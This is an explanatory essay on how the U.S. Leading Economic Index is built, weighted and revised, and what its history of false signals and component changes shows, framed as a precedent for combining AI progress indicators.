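# Composite Leading Economic Indices as a Precedent for Combining AI Indicators

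## What composite leading indices are and why people combine indicators

A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators by a fixed rule. Economists have built such indices for about a century to follow the business cycle, the irregular alternation of growth and contraction in an economy. A composite leading index is meant to turn before the economy as a whole does. The best known is the Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the United States, a monthly composite of ten series, or components. The Conference Board, a non-profit business research association, has published it since January 1996. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) traces the method to a list of indicators that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up in the 1930s at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The US Department of Commerce published the composites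 from the late 1960s until The Conference Board took over.

### What counts as a recession

The LEI is meant to warn of a target event, the start of a recession. In the United States, a committee of economists at the NBER sets the accepted dates of recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks for some depth, diffusion (breadth across the economy) and duration, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. In 2020, activity fell for only two months, from a peak in February to a low in April, but the committee still called it a recession because the fall was so deep and broad.

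To find the peak and the trough, the two turning points of a cycle, the committee examines six monthly series: real personal income less government transfers, payroll employment, employment as households report it, real consumer spending, real manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It gives them no fixed weights, though in recent decades it has put the most weight on the first two. It rejects the rule, common in the press, that two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP) make a recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives several reasons, among them that GDP is only one measure of activity and that two very small declines need not amount to a significant one. The rule would have missed the recession of 2001, when GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters.

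The committee deliberately waits until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred and until the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. It has never had to change a date since its creation in 1978. In that time it has announced six peaks, on average about seven months after they occurred, and six troughs, on average about 15 months after. The quickest announcement took four months (the peak of February 2020) and the slowest took 21 (the trough of March 1991). These delays are severe for anyone with a decision to make. The committee announced the peak of July 1990 in April 1991, a month after that recession had ended. It also announced the 2020 peak after the trough, and the 2001 peak in the month of the trough. So in half of these six recessions, the committee announced that a downturn had begun when the downturn was already over or just ending. This delay is much of the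 reason people want a leading index.

### Leading, coincident and lagging series

Economists sort indicators by when they turn. Leading indicators turn before overall activity, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn after it. The Conference Board computes a composite for each group. Its Coincident Economic Index (CEI) combines payroll employment, personal income less transfer payments, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. According to the handbook, the CEI matched the NBER's date exactly at eight of thirteen turning points and was within three months at the others. Some agreement is to be expected, because all four series are among the six that the NBER's dating committee uses. The lagging group, which helps confirm that a turn has happened, includes the average duration of unemployment, the ratio of inventories to sales and the interest rate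 that banks charge their safest borrowers.

The leading group gets most of the attention. The table below shows its ten components as the Conference Board (2026) listed them in May 2026. The reasons in the right-hand column mostly follow the 2001 handbook. The ISM index and the Leading Credit Index were added later, so the table gives the standard economic reasons for including them.

| Component of the LEI | Why it should turn early |
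|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | Employers usually change hours before they hire or lay off workers |
| Average weekly initial claims for unemployment insurance (with the sign reversed) | New claims respond to business conditions faster than total employment does |
| Manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials | Firms look at unfilled orders and stocks when they decide how much to produce |
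| ISM Index of New Orders, from a survey of purchasing managers | Orders come before the production that fills them |
| Manufacturers' new orders for nondefense capital goods, excluding aircraft | Businesses order equipment before factories build it |
| Building permits for new private housing units | Permits come before construction, which tends to move ahead of most other production |
| S&P 500 index of stock prices | Share prices reflect investors' expectations and interest rates |
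| Leading Credit Index, itself a composite of financial series | Borrowing tends to get harder before borrowers cut their spending |
| Yield spread: ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight | The spread narrows when monetary policy is tight, and a negative spread has a strong record before recessions |
| Average consumer expectations for business conditions | Households that expect bad times may put off purchases |

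These reasons differ in strength. A permit or an order precedes the activity almost mechanically. Stock prices and consumer expectations lead only to the extent that investors and households guess correctly, and both groups can be wrong at the same time.

### The case for combining

The first economic "barometers" relied on a single series. The European Union and United Nations' *Handbook on Cyclical Composite Indicators* (2017) mentions one based on the number of weddings and another based on the French central bank's loan portfolio. Analysts gave these up, mainly because one series could not represent the whole economy and its importance changed as the economy changed. Others then published many series side by side, such as the thirteen in William Beveridge's 1909 "pulse of the nation", but found that a long table gave no clear signal. The Harvard barometer, which Warren Persons developed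 in the following decade, divided each series by its standard deviation and combined them into three curves. It performed well before the 1920 crisis but failed badly before the 1929 one.

Modern practice still condenses several indicators into one index. A good indicator should conform to past business cycles, lead by a consistent interval, make economic sense, rest on sound data, move smoothly and appear promptly. The 2001 handbook acknowledges that no single series fully meets these criteria. It also quotes a 1975 argument by Victor Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan that recessions have no single proven cause and no fixed sequence of symptoms, so an indicator that helps in one downturn may be useless in the next. Because nobody knows beforehand which indicators will help, they advised relying on all the promising ones as a group.

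The components of the U.S. Leading Economic Index moved in different directions in the autumn of 2026. In September, five of the ten rose, led by the yield spread and factory hours, but a large decline in consumer expectations cancelled the gains and the index stayed flat, according to RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026). In October, the index fell by 0.3%, mostly because building permits were at their weakest since May 2020, while other components rose, as RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) reported. Someone watching only the yield spread in September would have formed the opposite view of the economy from someone watching only consumer expectations.

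There is a simple statistical argument for averaging such readings. Suppose that each of n indicators equals the true state of the economy plus an error with mean zero, that every error has the same variance s², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is then ns² from the errors taken singly plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. The average divides the sum by n, and so its variance is smaller by a factor of n²:

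error variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With ten indicators and unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance of the average is a tenth of a single indicator's. With r = 0.5 it is 55%, which is higher than the 50% for just two indicators with unrelated errors. Adding more indicators helps little, because the first term in the bracket does not shrink as n grows. At r = 0.5, twenty indicators bring the variance to 52.5%, and a thousand would still leave it above 50%. The benefit of adding a component therefore depends much more on whether its errors are independent of the others' than on how many components there already are.

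Four of the LEI's ten components come from manufacturing (one series on hours and three on orders), and three come from financial markets. A slump confined to factories would pull down several of the manufacturing components at once. The index's fall would then look like evidence of a broad slump, even though those four components partly repeat the same evidence.

The formula also assumes that every indicator carries the signal. Suppose only one of the ten responds to a coming recession and the other nine are pure noise. The average then moves a tenth as far as the good indicator, while the typical size of its error (the square root of the variance) falls only to about a third, even at r = 0. The good indicator alone would give a signal about three times as clear. Averaging still protects against relying on a bad indicator, which is useful when one cannot tell the good from the bad in advance.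 It does not reduce a bias that all the components share.

### Describing, forecasting and warning

People use composite indices to describe the present, to forecast growth, or to warn of an event, and an index that works for one use may fail at another. The CEI is meant to describe the present. A growth forecast is a number, so its error is the difference between that number and actual growth. For a warning, someone has to set a threshold for how far or how long the index must fall.

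A threshold can give a false signal, which is a warning with no event after it, or miss an event by giving no warning before it. The LEI's warning of a recession in 2022–2023 was a false signal. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Under an old rule of thumb, three consecutive monthly declines in the LEI signal a recession. The 2001 handbook lists thirteen such declines that began outside recessions between 1959 and 2000, and counts four of them as false (1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995). Requiring four declines instead of three removes the false signals of 1978 and 1987, but leaves the recessions that began in 1980 and 1981 without a warning. The number of false signals also depends on how early a warning can come and still count. The 1978 decline began fourteen months before a peak and counts as false only because the cut-off was twelve months.

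Lead time, the interval between a warning and its event, is just as easy to overstate. The Conference Board now says that the LEI anticipates turning points by around seven months, but a lead is useful only from the day someone could have known about it. The handbook lists a decline that began in May 1981 as leading the July 1981 peak by two months. The third monthly decline, which completes the signal, came in July itself, and in those years the index for a given month typically came out about five weeks after the month ended. A reader who followed the rule would have had the warning in early September, after the recession had begun.

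This makes it important to use real-time data, the figures available on the day of a forecast, before later revisions. In October 2026 the CEI's growth for September was reported as 0.3%, and a month later it was revised to 0.1%. The level of an index can shift even more. The May release put the LEI for April at 97.4. In July The Conference Board (2026) reported 99.1 for June, after a rise of 0.1% in May and a fall of 0.2% in June, which implies about 99.2 for April. Between the two releases came the yearly benchmark revision, which recalculates an index's whole history. Revisions can also make an index's record look better than it was. According to the European Union and United Nations' handbook, the list of components adopted in 1996 removed two false signals from the LEI's history, although users had seen both at the time.

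How well the index has performed also depends on what it is used for. The LEI fell markedly in 1966, 1984 and 1995 without a recession following, and the 2001 handbook defends it by pointing out that growth did weaken slightly afterwards. That is a fair defence if the index is meant to forecast growth, but a much weaker one if it is meant to warn of recessions, because an index that gets credit for any slowdown can hardly fail.

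People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly partial evidence: scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), the length of the tasks that systems can complete, spending on computing, adoption by firms and reports of incidents. These series are mixed and noisy, some of their errors are probably related, and AI has no agreed list of dated events, like the NBER's, against which to score a warning. What can we learn from economists' experience about combining them, and for which of the three uses?

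## How the Leading Economic Index is calculated

Each month, the Conference Board takes the change in each of the LEI's ten components (for four of them, the level), multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total, after a small adjustment, is the index's growth for the month. Some details of this calculation affect when the index falls, and so when people take it as a warning.

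### From ten series to one number

The procedure in The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* has six steps. It begins with the change in each component over the month. For most components this is a symmetric percentage change, where Xₜ is this month's value and Xₜ₋₁ is last month's:

xₜ = 200(Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁)/(Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁)

The usual percentage change divides by the earlier value, which makes rises look bigger than the falls that cancel them. Shiskin (1961), in *Technical Notes on Amplitude-Adjusted General Indexes, Adjusted Rates of Change*, gave the example of a series that alternates between 40 and 80. The usual formula gives rises of 100% and falls of 50%, which average to a 25% rise per month even though the series has no upward trend. The symmetric formula divides by the mean of the two values, so the rises and falls are both about 67% and the average is zero. For changes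 of a few percent, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

The second step is the weighting. Some series move much more than others from month to month, and a plain average would mostly follow the most erratic one. In Shiskin's data, stock prices moved by 3.0% in an average month and the liabilities of failed businesses by 17.3%. The Conference Board therefore works out vₓ, the standard deviation of each component's monthly changes, and weights each component by the inverse:

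rₓ = (1/vₓ) / Σ(1/v)

The sum in the denominator covers all ten components, so the weights add up to one. A component's contribution to the index is its change multiplied by its weight rₓ, also called its standardization factor, so mₓ = rₓxₓ. Since the factor is inversely proportional to the component's volatility, all ten contributions have the same standard deviation.

The third step adds the ten contributions to get the unadjusted growth of the index, i. The fourth adds a constant, the trend adjustment a, so that the LEI grows as fast as the CEI over the long run:

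i′ = i + a, where a = average monthly growth of the CEI − average monthly growth of the unadjusted LEI

The fifth step applies the adjusted growth to last month's level:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(200 + i′)/(200 − i′)

This is the symmetric formula solved for the new level. The calculation starts from 100 in January 1959 and runs forward one month at a time. The last step rescales the series to average 100 in 2016, which does not change the growth rates.

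Readers can check this calculation against the July 2006 figures in The Conference Board's *U.S. Leading Economic Indicators and Related Composite Indexes for July 2006* (2006). Factory hours rose from 41.3 to 41.5 a week, a symmetric change of 0.48%. Their factor was then 0.2542, so they added 0.12 percentage points to the index's growth. Building permits fell from 1,869,000 to 1,747,000, a symmetric change of −6.7%, and with a factor of 0.0266 they subtracted 0.18 points. The other eight contributions were between −0.04 and 0.03, and all ten summed to −0.07. The trend adjustment, then −0.0164, brought the total to −0.09. Applying this change to June's level of 138.2 gives 138.1, the figure the Conference Board published.

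Rounding can make small movements look larger. In an example from The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes*, growth of 0.06% takes the index from 105.2 to 105.26, which rounds to 105.3, so a reader comparing the rounded levels sees a rise of 0.1%.

The trend adjustment has a larger effect. Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions for The Conference Board Leading Economic Index*, calculated that the CEI grew by an average of 0.24% a month from 1959 to 1983 and 0.15% from 1984 to 2009. The Conference Board has since used a separate adjustment for each period. In February 2022 the adjustment was 0.1156 for the years up to 1983 and −0.0735 for the years since. With the same total contributions, growth is therefore 0.19 percentage points lower in January 1984 than in December 1983. The later adjustment takes almost 0.9% off the index over a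 year. It also turns some months of slight growth into declines, which matters to anyone who counts consecutive declines as a warning.

### What the weights measure

The table below shows the factors that The Conference Board (2022) adopted in February 2022. The Conference Board updates them once a year. The last column, calculated from the factors, gives the reading at which each component adds 0.1 percentage points to the index's monthly growth.

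| Component | Factor | Enters as | Reading that adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | 0.2373 | Change | Rise of 0.42% |
| Initial claims for unemployment insurance | 0.0140 | Change, sign reversed | Fall of 7.1% |
| New orders for consumer goods and materials | 0.0779 | Change | Rise of 1.3% |
| ISM Index of New Orders | 0.1702 | Level | 0.59 standard deviations above its average |
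| New orders for nondefense capital goods, excluding aircraft | 0.0459 | Change | Rise of 2.2% |
| Building permits | 0.0307 | Change | Rise of 3.3% |
| S&P 500 | 0.0419 | Change | Rise of 2.4% |
| Leading Credit Index | 0.0991 | Level, sign reversed | −1.0 |
| Yield spread | 0.1247 | Level | 0.80 percentage points |
| Consumer expectations | 0.1583 | Level | 0.63 standard deviations above their average |

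With these factors, a 1% change in factory hours counted as much as a 17% change in initial claims (0.2373/0.0140 ≈ 17). The factor for hours is larger because hours vary much less from month to month than claims do. A typical monthly change in hours therefore moves the index about as much as a typical monthly change in claims, so the larger factor does not make hours the more important component.

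The formula for the factors also takes no account of how well a component forecasts recessions. Levanon and colleagues at the Conference Board tested this separately. For each component, they fitted a model that estimated the probability of recession from the component's readings one and two quarters earlier, then scored the estimates against the recessions between 1959 and 2011, with a lower score for smaller errors. Initial claims did best, at 0.173. Hours came seventh of the ten components at that time, at 0.242. The real money supply and an index of supplier deliveries came last, at 0.272 and 0.277. Recessions occurred in 16% of quarters, and in the usual form of this score, a forecast of 16% for every quarter would have scored about 0.27. The last two components therefore carried almost no information about recessions on their own, but the weighting gave them the same typical influence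 on the index as claims.

Even so, the index scored 0.140, better than any of its components. That supports combining them, even with weights that ignore forecasting ability. The support is limited because the models were scored on the same recessions they were fitted to.

A single extreme episode can change a factor considerably. In 2006, a 1% change in hours counted as much as a 7.6% change in claims. In 2022, it counted as much as a 17% change. The 2022 factors come from data for May 1990 to December 2020, which include the spring of 2020, when new claims multiplied within weeks. That jump is the most likely reason for the shift, since it greatly raised the standard deviation of claims. If so, claims, the component with the best record of signaling recessions, lost weight because they rose so sharply in the 2020 recession.

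A large factor also magnifies small measurement errors. The official series gives factory hours to the nearest tenth of an hour. With the 2022 factor, a change of one tenth of an hour (six minutes a week) from a level of 41.3 hours moved the index by 0.06%. From February to July 2006, each month's contribution from hours was 0, 0.06 or 0.12, so rounding in this one series can determine whether the index appears to rise or fall.

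### Components that enter as levels

Four of the ten components enter the calculation as levels: the ISM index, consumer expectations, the Leading Credit Index and the yield spread. The two surveys are used this way because their levels already describe a change. The ISM survey asks purchasing managers whether orders rose, stayed the same or fell, and a reading above 50 means that more of them reported a rise than a fall. If the index stays at 40 for six months, orders have probably been falling for six months, but the change in the index is zero. Levanon and colleagues compared taking the change of such an index to differencing a series twice. In their recession test, the ISM index scored 0.198 as a level and 0.267 as a change.

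The Conference Board first normalizes each survey by subtracting its historical average and dividing by its standard deviation. The neutral point is then that average, which may not be 50. If the average is 54, a reading of 52 lowers the LEI even though more firms report rising orders than falling ones.

The yield spread enters the index in percentage points, without normalization, so a spread of zero has no effect. Until 2005 the Conference Board used the change in the spread instead. Haver Analytics' *June Leading Indicators Up, Revisions Suggest Improved Prospects* (2005) explained that under the new method the spread lowers the index only when it is inverted (negative). In June 2006 the spread narrowed from 0.17 to 0.12 points but still added 0.01 to the index's growth. In July it fell to −0.15 and subtracted 0.02.

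This treatment can make the index fall month after month while the economy stands still. Suppose that the spread stays at −1.5 points and that the other nine contributions are all zero: hours, claims, orders, permits and share prices do not change, the surveys stay at their averages and the credit index stays at zero. With the 2022 factors, the monthly growth of the index is

−1.5 × 0.1247 − 0.0735 = −0.187 − 0.0735 ≈ −0.26%

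After three months the index has met the old rule of thumb for a recession signal, and after a year it has fallen by 3.1%, although no component has worsened since the first month. The trend adjustment contributes to this decline. If the other nine contributions are zero, the index falls whenever the spread is below about 0.59 points (0.0735/0.1247), so it can fall even when the spread is positive.

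Counting an indicator's level every month makes sense for a survey of orders, where a steady low reading means that orders keep falling. The yield spread is a gap between two interest rates, and a steady gap does not by itself mean that anything is shrinking. Counting it every month assumes that an inversion adds to the risk of recession for as long as it lasts. That is plausible if tight monetary policy harms the economy gradually, and the level of the spread had the second-best score in the recession test. But it also means that an inversion everyone has known about for a year can keep pushing the index down. Inversions can last a long time. According to The Conference Board (2025), the spread made a positive contribution in January 2025 for the first time since November 2022.

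Components that enter as levels can also have more influence over longer periods than their factors suggest. Their factors appear to equalize the volatility of the levels, not of the monthly changes. The normalized ISM index should have a standard deviation of about one, so the ratio of its factor to the spread's (0.1702/0.1247) implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the spread, far more than the spread moved in any month of early 2006.

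Suppose the monthly contributions of two components have the same standard deviation, s. If one component's contributions are independent from month to month, rises and falls partly cancel, and its six-month total has a standard deviation of √6 × s, or about 2.4s. If the other makes the same contribution in all six months, its total has a standard deviation of 6s. Real components fall between these extremes, but levels usually change slowly and changes often reverse. The surveys, the credit index and the yield spread, which enter the index as levels, are therefore likely to have an outsized effect on the LEI's six-month growth rate, which many people watch more closely than the monthly figure.

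### Estimates for late data

When the Conference Board published the January 2022 index on 18 February, it did not yet have January figures for the two series on manufacturers' orders, so it estimated them, a practice known as imputation. It did the same for two of the four components of the CEI.

The estimate for most late components comes from an autoregression, an equation that predicts a series from its own past. Levanon and colleagues used the changes of the previous two months and a constant:

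x̂ₜ = c + b₁xₜ₋₁ + b₂xₜ₋₂

Here x̂ₜ is the estimated change, and c, b₁ and b₂ are fitted to past data. If a component has neither a figure nor an estimate, the Conference Board scales up the other components' factors so that they still add to one.

Imputation lets the index use current share prices, interest rates and factory hours without waiting for the slowest series, and the Conference Board reports that its research found real gains from this. But an imputed value contains no new information about the current month. If orders collapse in January after two ordinary months, the equation still predicts an ordinary January. In July 2006, the two imputed series on orders contributed 0.01 and −0.01. Over the previous five months, the contributions of consumer-goods orders had ranged from −0.10 to 0.10, and those of capital-goods orders from −0.13 to 0.20. The index may therefore miss part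 of a sharp turn when it is first published.

The Conference Board replaces the estimates when the actual figures become available. Each monthly release revises only the previous six months, and the yearly benchmark revision corrects older data.

### The diffusion index

The Conference Board also publishes a diffusion index, which measures how widespread a movement is among the LEI's components. *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* assigns each component 1 if it rises by more than 0.05%, 0.5 if it changes by less than that, and 0 if it falls by more than 0.05%. The signs are reversed for initial claims. The diffusion index is the sum of these values, divided by the number of components and multiplied by 100.

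In July 1997, factory hours stayed the same and scored 0.5. Supplier deliveries and the yield spread fell and scored 0. The other seven components scored 1, including claims, which fell from 337,200 to 305,200 a week. The total of 7.5 gives a diffusion index of 75. The six-month version compares each component with its value six months earlier. From June to December 1997, six of the ten improved, which gives 60.

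The yield spread is again a special case. In the 1997 example, it counts as falling because it narrowed. The diffusion indexes published for several months of 2006 can be reproduced only if the spread counts as rising whenever it is positive, even in months when it narrowed. This matches how the LEI has treated the spread since 2005, but it means the diffusion index no longer simply shows how many components are improving.

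The diffusion index and the LEI can point in opposite directions. In July 2006 five components rose, four fell and the money supply barely changed, so the diffusion index was slightly positive, at 55, but the LEI fell by 0.1%. The five rising components added 0.19 points, but the drop in building permits alone subtracted 0.18, and small declines in other components made the total negative. Someone who saw only the LEI could have mistaken a problem mainly in housing for a general one.

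Shiskin compared the two kinds of measure on data for 1948 to 1958 and found that they usually moved together. He noted that diffusion indexes have an advantage when a strike causes a violent movement in one series. The movement can distort an average, but a diffusion index counts the series only as one that fell. This is a weakness when the size of a fall matters, because a 1% fall in permits counts the same as a 30% fall.

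### What the method gains and gives up

The method's most obvious advantage is transparency. Anyone with the component data and the published factors can reproduce the index and see which components moved it, as in the July 2006 example. Publishing the rule does not prevent errors, though. In January 2004 the Conference Board corrected a programming mistake that had affected the calculation since January 2002. It said the correction did not change the index's cyclical behavior.

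Another advantage of basing the weights on volatility is that they are not fitted to a handful of recessions. The sample for the 2022 factors covers 368 months, which is enough to estimate how much a series normally moves, but only four recessions began in it (in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020). Because the ten weights must add up to one, nine of them can be chosen freely. A statistician who chose them to match four recessions could easily fit the past perfectly but fail in the next downturn, especially as recessions differ in their causes.

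However, the method leaves out some useful evidence. It gives a component with a poor forecasting record the same typical monthly influence as one with a good record. It also doesn't adjust for overlap among the manufacturing series, because the factors depend only on each series' volatility, not on how closely it moves with the others. Because the method simply adds the components' contributions, a fall in permits has the same effect whether credit is easy or tight, even if it is the combination of falling permits and tight credit that tends to precede a recession.

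Past recessions do influence the choice of components. The Conference Board used the recession test of Levanon and colleagues to help decide which series to keep and which to replace, and replacing a series sets its weight to zero.

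## How the index's components were chosen, replaced and reweighted

Economists have revised the list of leading indicators about once a decade since 1938. They often replaced a series because better data had become available. They also dropped series that had given poor signals, but those decisions are harder to judge, because removing a component that failed in the last recession usually improves the index's past record whether or not it helps predict the next recession.

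### The first lists and the scoring of candidates

Mitchell and Burns published their list in May 1938, during a recession and when data were scarce. It covered only recoveries. The list included some series that the index still uses in some form, such as the length of the working week and stock prices, but also the production of cars, trucks and inner tubes. According to The Conference Board's 2001 handbook, car production had led recoveries by six months and pig iron by three. Mitchell and Burns warned against relying on a single series to date a recovery, because such leads varied.

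Geoffrey Moore, also at the NBER, revised the list in 1950 and 1960. He dropped the narrow industry series and added new orders for durable goods and the number of newly incorporated businesses, then corporate profits and the change in inventories. In 1967 he and Julius Shiskin introduced a system that gave each candidate up to 100 points on six criteria.

| Criterion | Points | What it requires |
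|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20 | An economic reason for the series to turn when it does |
| Statistical adequacy | 20 | Reliable collection and processing of the data |
| Conformity | 20 | Rises and falls that match past business cycles |
| Timing | 20 | A consistent lead (or lag) at turning points |
| Smoothness | 10 | Monthly movements that are not too erratic |
| Currency | 10 | Prompt publication |

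Only conformity and timing, worth 40 points together, depended directly on how well a series matched past cycles. A series that matched every past cycle but had unreliable data and no economic rationale could score at most 60. This gave some protection against choosing series on coincidence alone, but in practice the protection was weaker, because anyone judging a series' economic significance usually already knows how it behaved before past recessions and can find a rationale to fit.

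Until 1989, the Commerce Department also multiplied each component's volatility weight by a factor based on its score. The Conference Board later considered restoring these performance weights but decided that the extra complication outweighed the benefit.

### Revisions under the Commerce Department

In 1961, the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, began publishing the NBER's indicators monthly, but only selected officials saw the composite indexes until November 1968. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), another Commerce agency, took over the program in 1972. It soon began a full review with Victor Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan, which led to a major revision in 1975.

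The main change was to adjust components for inflation. When prices rise quickly, the dollar value of orders can grow while factories receive fewer orders, so an index of dollar values can keep rising as the economy turns down. The revision also added the money supply, liquid assets and supplier deliveries (the share of purchasing managers who report slower deliveries, a sign of strong demand). It removed consumer installment debt, which had been added only in 1966, because the figures came out late and their timing had become erratic. Later changes were smaller. The department replaced liquid assets with a measure of credit in 1983 and dropped one component in 1987. In 1989 it dropped two more and added two, including consumer expectations.

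Two essays in the handbook differ on what the revisions achieved. Philip Klein, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, argued in 1999 that nearly all the changes reflected better data. For instance, building permits replaced construction contracts because builders obtain permits earlier, and claims for unemployment insurance replaced the layoff rate because they cover the labor market more fully. Four of the ten components on the 1996 list had ancestors on the 1938 list. Klein found very few series that analysts had removed because their timing had changed.

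Barry Beckman, who had headed the BEA's indicators branch, wrote that the revisions had improved the index's historical record by correcting its failures in earlier cycles, but that nobody can foresee what will be unusual about the next one. He said the version in use at the time gave no timely, clear warning of most of the five recessions that occurred while the Commerce Department published the index.

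The two accounts are compatible. Most changes may well have been improvements in data, as Klein said, but removing one or two components that gave false signals is enough to make the index's whole history look better.

### The 1996 list

The BEA gave up the program in 1995 because it wanted to spend its limited budget on measuring output, prices and investment. It thought a private organization could run the indexes, partly because the NBER's committee already supplied an independent standard for judging them. The Conference Board, which took over the indexes, can change them but has no say in the recession dates used to judge them.

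Its first revision, in December 1996, removed the change in prices of sensitive materials and the change in unfilled orders for durable goods. Both tended to give false signals, and the Conference Board found no reliable replacements. Materials prices had been on every earlier list in some form, but since the early 1980s they had risen and fallen repeatedly without corresponding recessions. The revision added the yield spread because forecasters already used it widely.

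The handbook supports the new list partly by comparing when the old and new indices peaked before the recession that began in July 1990. The old index peaked 18 months ahead and the new one six months ahead, which the handbook treats as an improvement because the signal came closer to the event. But the new index had reached a higher peak 25 months before the recession, so the six-month lead depends on which peak is counted.

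In 2011, Levanon and colleagues put the lead of the index then in use back at 18 months. The components were still those of 1996, but the Conference Board had changed the calculation in 2005 and the underlying data had been revised many times. The lead for a recession long past had moved from 18 months to six and back, so it is weak evidence for any particular list of components.

### Changes to the calculation in 2001 and 2005

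Until 2001, the calculation scaled the LEI's monthly changes to make them as volatile as the CEI's, so that the indexes would be easier to compare. The Conference Board dropped the scaling because monthly changes are too erratic to mean much, and because it had almost no effect on the LEI's behavior. With or without it, the LEI reached its peaks and troughs in the same months, and its monthly changes explained about 18% of the variance in the CEI's.

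Even an otherwise harmless change of scale can mislead people who use a threshold. The handbook's recession rule requires a large enough six-month fall in the LEI and declines in more than half of its components. With the 2001 revision, the Conference Board moved the threshold for the fall from −2% to −3.5% at an annual rate. Anyone who applied the old threshold to the new index would have seen warnings more often.

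Preliminary figures in the handbook show why the Conference Board switched in 2005 from the yield spread's monthly change to its level. From 1957 to 1990, the spread was widest 11 to 47 months before a recession and then began to narrow. Using the monthly change therefore pulled the index down years too early in some cycles. It could also push the index up while the spread was still negative, if the inversion was easing. Using the level avoids both problems.

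The other change in 2005 restored the trend adjustment, which the Commerce Department had dropped in 1993 and the Conference Board had at first declined to bring back. The Conference Board said the adjustment makes the LEI easier to interpret and use. That reason concerns presentation, but the adjustment also affects how often the index falls.

### Why the money supply left the index

The money supply is the clearest case of a component that worked for a time and then stopped working. It entered the index in 1975 as M1, a narrow measure, and M2 replaced it later that decade. M2 consists of cash, checking and savings deposits, small time deposits and money market funds. The index used real M2, or M2 adjusted for inflation.

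The argument for including real M2 was that when money grows more slowly than prices, bank lending may shrink in real terms, making economic growth harder. According to the handbook's preliminary figures, real M2 turned down between 7 and 24 months before the recessions that began in 1969, 1973, 1980 and 1990, but missed those of 1960 and 1981.

Klein pointed out that money differed from the other components because it depends on an outside agency, the Federal Reserve. If the Federal Reserve changed how it conducted policy, the link between money and later growth could weaken. This appears to be a large part of what happened. *Using a Leading Credit Index to Predict Turning Points* (Levanon, Manini and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Federal Reserve moved from targeting the money supply to targeting the federal funds rate, and relied more on managing expectations about inflation and interest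 rates. Meanwhile, deregulation was changing how banks and other lenders supplied credit.

Real M2 led the economy until the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s it began to lag the CEI, and in the 2000s it tended to move in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that investors who fear a recession sell shares and put the money into deposits and money market funds, which count as M2, so real M2 may rise.

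Before the recession that began in December 2007, real M2 kept growing and made the largest positive contribution to the LEI. This helped keep the index roughly flat from January 2006 to the middle of 2007, and reduced its fall in the second half of that year.

By then real M2 had been performing poorly for more than a decade. The Conference Board had reviewed the indexes with its advisory panel in 1998 and seen little or no merit in another large change. In 1999, Klein found little sign that the leading indicators were getting worse. Reviewers who looked only at recessions could hardly have noticed the problem, because no recession began between July 1990 and March 2001.

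When researchers at the Conference Board did test real M2, they found strong evidence against it. Besides the recession test described earlier, Levanon and colleagues tested each indicator's timing. Recessions covered 34 quarters between 1959 and 2011, so they used a statistical model to identify the 34 quarters when each indicator was most likely to be in a weak phase. An indicator gained a point for each of these quarters that fell within the three quarters before a recession or during one, excluding the recession's last two quarters. It lost a point for each that fell in the last quarter of a recession or during an expansion. The yield spread scored 17 and unemployment claims scored 12. Real M2 scored −2, and 12 of its 34 weak quarters were far from any recession.

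### The credit index and the 2008 crisis

In January 2012, the Conference Board replaced real M2 with its new Leading Credit Index for the months since 1990. The Conference Board (2012) called the changes of that month the first major overhaul of the LEI's components since 1996. The credit index combines six series:

- the two-year swap spread, which is the gap between the fixed rate on a two-year interest-rate swap and the yield on a two-year Treasury note
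- the gap between three-month LIBOR, a rate at which large banks said they could borrow from each other without collateral, and the yield on three-month Treasury bills
- the money that investors owe their brokers for securities bought on credit
- the share of individual investors who are optimistic about stocks minus the share who are pessimistic
- a Federal Reserve survey that asks banks whether they are tightening business loans to large and medium-sized firms
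- the financial sector's borrowing through repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans secured by securities

The researchers weighted the six series using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. The weights therefore reflect how the series move together, and the researchers did not fit them to recessions.

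Hindsight is harder to rule out in the choice of series. The Conference Board announced in March 2010 that it was considering replacing real M2 with an indicator of financial conditions. A recession that had spread through bank funding, repurchase agreements and credit had ended less than a year earlier, and several of the six series measure those markets. The credit index begins in May 1990, so it covers only three recessions, the first of which began that July.

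The lead-time evidence for replacing real M2 with the credit index comes mostly from two recessions. The change lengthened the LEI's lead from 11 to 14 months before the 2001 recession and from five to 21 months before the 2007 one. It could have little effect on the leads for earlier recessions, because the index still uses real M2 before 1990. With all the changes of 2012 included, the standard deviation of the leads rose from 4.2 to 5.2 months, so the new index did worse on consistency of timing, one of Moore and Shiskin's criteria. The Conference Board had counted a shorter lead as progress in 1996, but in 2012 Levanon and colleagues defended the much longer lead before the 2007 recession as in line with how the economy had developed.

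The recession test supports removing real M2 more clearly than it supports replacing it with the credit index. Removing real M2 without replacing it improved the old index's score from 0.140 to 0.135. In a later comparison, substituting the credit index improved the score from 0.151 to 0.142. These gains are similar in size, but the different starting scores prevent an exact comparison. For recessions two to three quarters ahead, the old index did slightly better than the version with the credit index (0.177 against 0.178).

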